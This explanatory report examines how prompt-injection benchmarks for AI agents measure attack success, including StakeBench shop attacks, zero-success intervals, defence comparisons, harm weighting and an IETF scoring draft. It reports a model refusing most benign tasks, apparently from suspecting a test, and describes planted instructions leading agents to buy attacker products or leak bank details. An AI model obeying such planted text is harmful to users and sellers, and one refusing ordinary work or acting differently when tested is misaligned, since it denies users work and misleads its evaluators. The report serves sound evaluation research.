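Suppose Flash Lite can finish the attacker's tasks as often as users' tasks, 27.8% of the time. Even if it always reached and obeyed the planted text, its ASR would be about 28%. If it also reached the text in only 27.8% of runs, its ASR would be about 8%. The actual rate is lower, so Flash Lite may also have some resistance to the attack. This calculation is rough because the attacker's tasks could be easier or harder than the users'. AgentDojo has an option to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, which would measure how often Flash Lite can finish those tasks.

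Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, measured how much the first of these steps matters. Their benchmark, StakeBench, tests web agents in a simulated online shop. In one experiment, they planted an instruction to buy the attacker's preferred product. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the shop's home page, and in 97.2% when it started at the planted instruction. If the agent was equally likely to follow the instruction once it reached it in both conditions, it reached the instruction in only about 73% of the runs from the home page (70.8 ÷ 97.2). An update that made the agent better at navigating the shop could therefore raise its ASR without making it more likely to follow the instructions it finds.

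GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero is good evidence that it resists these particular attacks. Incapacity can't explain the result, because GPT-5.5 completed more ordinary tasks than any other model, and the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in more than a third of cases. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as general immunity.

To separate these explanations, a tester can log whether the planted text reached the agent, which would also catch undelivered attacks like those Shaw found. If the agent reads the text and could carry out the attacker's task but doesn't, the tester can then try a stronger attack. If that fails too, there is much stronger evidence that the agent is actually resistant.

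### Models that may recognise the test

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, although these contained no attack. They suspect that the model associated AgentDojo's environment with prompt injection and became cautious. If so, its low benign utility might be partly an artefact of the benchmark.

The same refusals could make the model look more secure, because an agent that refuses a task at the start never reads the planted text. If Fable 5 refused equally often under attack, and no attacks succeeded on the tasks it refused, its ASR would be about 3.2% on the tasks it attempted, compared with 1.5% on all tasks.

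However, the refusal count is hard to reconcile with the table. A benign utility of 69.1% means 67 completed tasks, so at least 22 tasks would have to count as both refused and completed. Perhaps the refusals came from a different set of runs. The explanation also needs testing, since Fable 5 may be too cautious with this kind of work. A tester could change the names of the people, companies and tools, keep the tasks the same, and see whether refusals become less common.

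The same problem could affect other kinds of test. If a model acts differently when it suspects it is being tested, the results will be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness as an issue for fixed tests. The company combines these tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and deployment. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening.

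A model can also do well because the test was in its training data, which is called contamination. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who trains a new version of a system on a benchmark's contents and then runs the benchmark again. The old and new versions' scores are no longer comparable, even though the procedure was identical both times.

AgentDojo's tasks, attacks and reference solutions have been public since 2024, so a developer could have trained on them without meaning to. Fable 5's refusals are weak evidence that this happened, because a model could also have learned about AgentDojo from papers that describe it, or have recognised an artificial environment without knowing the benchmark.

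A sharp drop in performance on new cases would be better evidence of contamination, but only if the new cases were as difficult as the public ones. CAISI's new attacks worked far more often than AgentDojo's, possibly because testers had developed them for the target model. The withheld attacks in b3 are deliberately stronger than the published ones, so a gap between the two wouldn't show contamination either. AgentHarm's withheld tasks might be more useful if they are about as difficult as its public ones.

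*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on autonomous agents in computer security, recommends work on benchmarks that generate new tests as threats change. Such benchmarks would make memorised answers less useful, but their scores would be harder to compare from year to year. Keeping a small set of secret cases unchanged could provide a common basis for comparison.

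### What zero successes can show

When every attack fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. The upper end of the 95% Wilson interval after zero successes in n independent trials is

3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. For Shaw's 43 attacks, this gives 8.2%. An agent that fell for 8.2% of attacks would still have about a 1 in 40 chance of resisting all 43, since 0.918^43 is about 0.025. For 949 trials, the upper limit falls to 0.4%.

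GPT-5.5's 949 cases on MultiAgentDojo aren't independent, though, because they combine 97 user tasks with only 35 attacker goals. The table shows how the upper limit depends on what a tester treats as an independent trial.

| Independent trial | Number | Upper limit after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| Each case | 949 | 0.4% |
| Each user task | 97 | 3.8% |
| Each attacker goal | 35 | 9.9% |

The last row would be right if the outcome depended entirely on the attacker's goal. In practice it will depend partly on the goal, partly on the user's task and partly on chance. Survey statisticians use a formula for grouped data of this kind:

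effective number of trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the average number of cases in a group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group. Each of the 35 goals appears in about 27 cases. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the 949 cases would be equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 2.5%. The same correlation would widen Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval from 22–27% to roughly 18–31%. The formula does not account for cases also sharing user tasks, so the true uncertainty could be greater.

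A tester cannot estimate the correlation from 949 failures, because the results are all the same. The tester would have to estimate it from a model against which some attacks succeeded, such as GPT-4.1, and assume that GPT-5.5 is similar. None of these limits applies to a different kind of attack, however many cases the tester runs.

### How many attacks a comparison needs

Uncertainty matters even more when a tester wants to know whether a defence helped. Shaw calculates that detecting a fall in ASR from 60% to 35% takes 62 attacks with the defence and 62 without it. "Detecting" here means having an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives this number:

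n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

In the formula, a and b are the two ASRs, p is their average, and 0.84 is the multiplier for an 80% chance of detection. With a = 0.60 and b = 0.35, the formula gives (1.384 + 0.575)² ÷ 0.0625 = 61.4, which rounds up to 62 attacks. With Shaw's 43 attacks, the chance of detecting a fall from 0.60 to 0.35 is only about 65%.

Smaller differences need far more attacks, as the same formula shows.

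| ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence | Attacks needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 62 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,319 |

A defence that cuts a frontier model's ASR from 2% to 1% could be well worth having, but even AgentDojo's 949 cases are probably too few to detect the improvement. One of Shaw's defences stopped the only successful attack on GPT-5.6 Terra, reducing its ASR from 2.3% to zero. Shaw rightly doesn't call this an improvement, since the difference is far from statistically significant, but the result doesn't show that the defence was useless either.

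These numbers are for independent attacks, so a benchmark with many related cases needs more cases. Running the same cases with and without the defence can reduce the number needed.

### Who is harmed, and how badly

An ASR gives every success the same weight. In AgentDojo, an attack that gets the agent to recommend a hotel the attacker chose counts the same as one that gets it to send the attacker as much of the user's money as possible.

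Giving every successful attack equal weight can rank agents in the wrong order. In an invented version of the vendor case, each agent faces 100 attacks. Agent A emails the bank details to the attacker five times. Agent B does so once and adds an advertisement to the checklist 19 times. Their ASRs are 5% and 20%, so agent A looks four times as secure. But if the company counts an advertisement as 1 point of harm and a leak as 100, the average harm per attack is 5 points for agent A and 1.19 for agent B, so agent B is much safer. Because another company might choose different weights, testers can help most by reporting the rate for each kind of harm separately.

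The victim may also be someone other than the user. In StakeBench, an attacker can write product reviews, set ratings or edit a seller's product information. Wang and colleagues wrote 264 cases, 156 of them indirect injections, and grouped them by who is harmed. They ran each case three times on two web agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the results for indirect injections, averaged over the two models.

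| Victim | Examples of harm | Attack succeeded: NanoBrowser | Attack succeeded: BrowserUse | User's task disrupted: NanoBrowser | User's task disrupted: BrowserUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Unwanted purchase, leaked personal data | 49.5% | 50.5% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| Seller | Cancelled order, distorted rating | 60.0% | 56.7% | 35.0% | 38.7% |

Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted fewer than a fifth of their tasks, so many victims would see a completed task and have no reason to suspect an attack. Attacks on sellers succeeded more often, and a benchmark that considered only the user's interests could miss them. If a planted review persuades an agent to buy a similar product from another seller, the user may be happy with it, but the original seller loses a sale.

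The choice of goals also had a large effect on the ASR. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs with BrowserUse and 79.2% with NanoBrowser when the attacker's product was the kind the user wanted, but in 30.6% and 27.8% when it was a different kind. A benchmark in which most of the attacker's products are the kind the user wants would therefore produce a much higher ASR for the same agents, even though users might lose less from each successful attack.

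Wang and colleagues also describe harm to the platform as a by-product of nearly every attack. This follows largely from their definitions, which label every indirect attack on a user or seller as an attack on the platform too. Their main results separate the victims but weight every success equally, so a leaked address counts as much as an unwanted purchase. They used GPT-5 as both a judge and one of the tested models. Its judgments of attack success matched human labels in 90.7% of the runs they checked, but its error rate could still differ between agents.

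### A proposal for common reporting

Standard definitions would make some of these comparisons easier. In July 2026, Han, Chen and colleagues at China Mobile proposed a common scoring system to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Their proposal, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, is an Internet-Draft, which the IETF treats as work in progress and not as a standard. It expires in January 2027.

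The draft has 55 metrics in four groups, which cover the model, its interactions, its operation over time, and basic security such as permissions and software supply chains. Each metric is a pass rate, the number of tests passed divided by the number run, and a test that times out counts as a failure. The evaluator takes a weighted average of the metrics in each group, then of the four groups, to get a score out of 100. A score of 80 or more means low risk, 60 to 80 medium risk, and below 60 high risk. The draft requires high-risk agents to go offline immediately.

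Han and colleagues let evaluators adjust the weights to suit the agent and its use. This is sensible for one company's decisions but makes scores harder to compare. Suppose an agent scores 95 for the model, 50 for interactions, 80 for operation and 90 for basic security. With equal weights, its total is 78.75, which is medium risk. With weights of 40%, 10%, 20% and 30%, its total is 86, which is low risk.

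An agent can also get a high total despite a serious weakness. Indirect injection is one of 14 metrics in the interaction group, so with equal weights throughout, failing every test of it would lower the total by less than two points. The draft requires a low-risk agent to have no medium-risk or high-risk defects, which could rule out such an agent, but it doesn't define those defect levels. None of the 55 metrics measures how often the agent completes ordinary work, so an agent could improve many of its scores by refusing more requests.

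The draft's advice on disclosure is more useful for comparisons. Han and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a score also describe the agent, the test environment, the boundaries of the test and any relevant constraints. Otherwise, they warn, readers may assume that one version's score applies to a whole product line. But they advise caution about releasing complete test data, since attackers could use it to learn an agent's limits. Withholding data would make it harder for outside researchers to check the results.

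The recommended disclosures don't explicitly include the attack budget, the judge's error rates or a confidence interval. In the vendor case, a more complete write-up might give the model and harness and state that the agent emailed bank details to an outsider for 12 of 100 different checklists, with one attempt at each and a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 20%. It would also state that the agent completed 88 of 100 clean checklists, and that two people read 50 of the logs and agreed with the success check every time.
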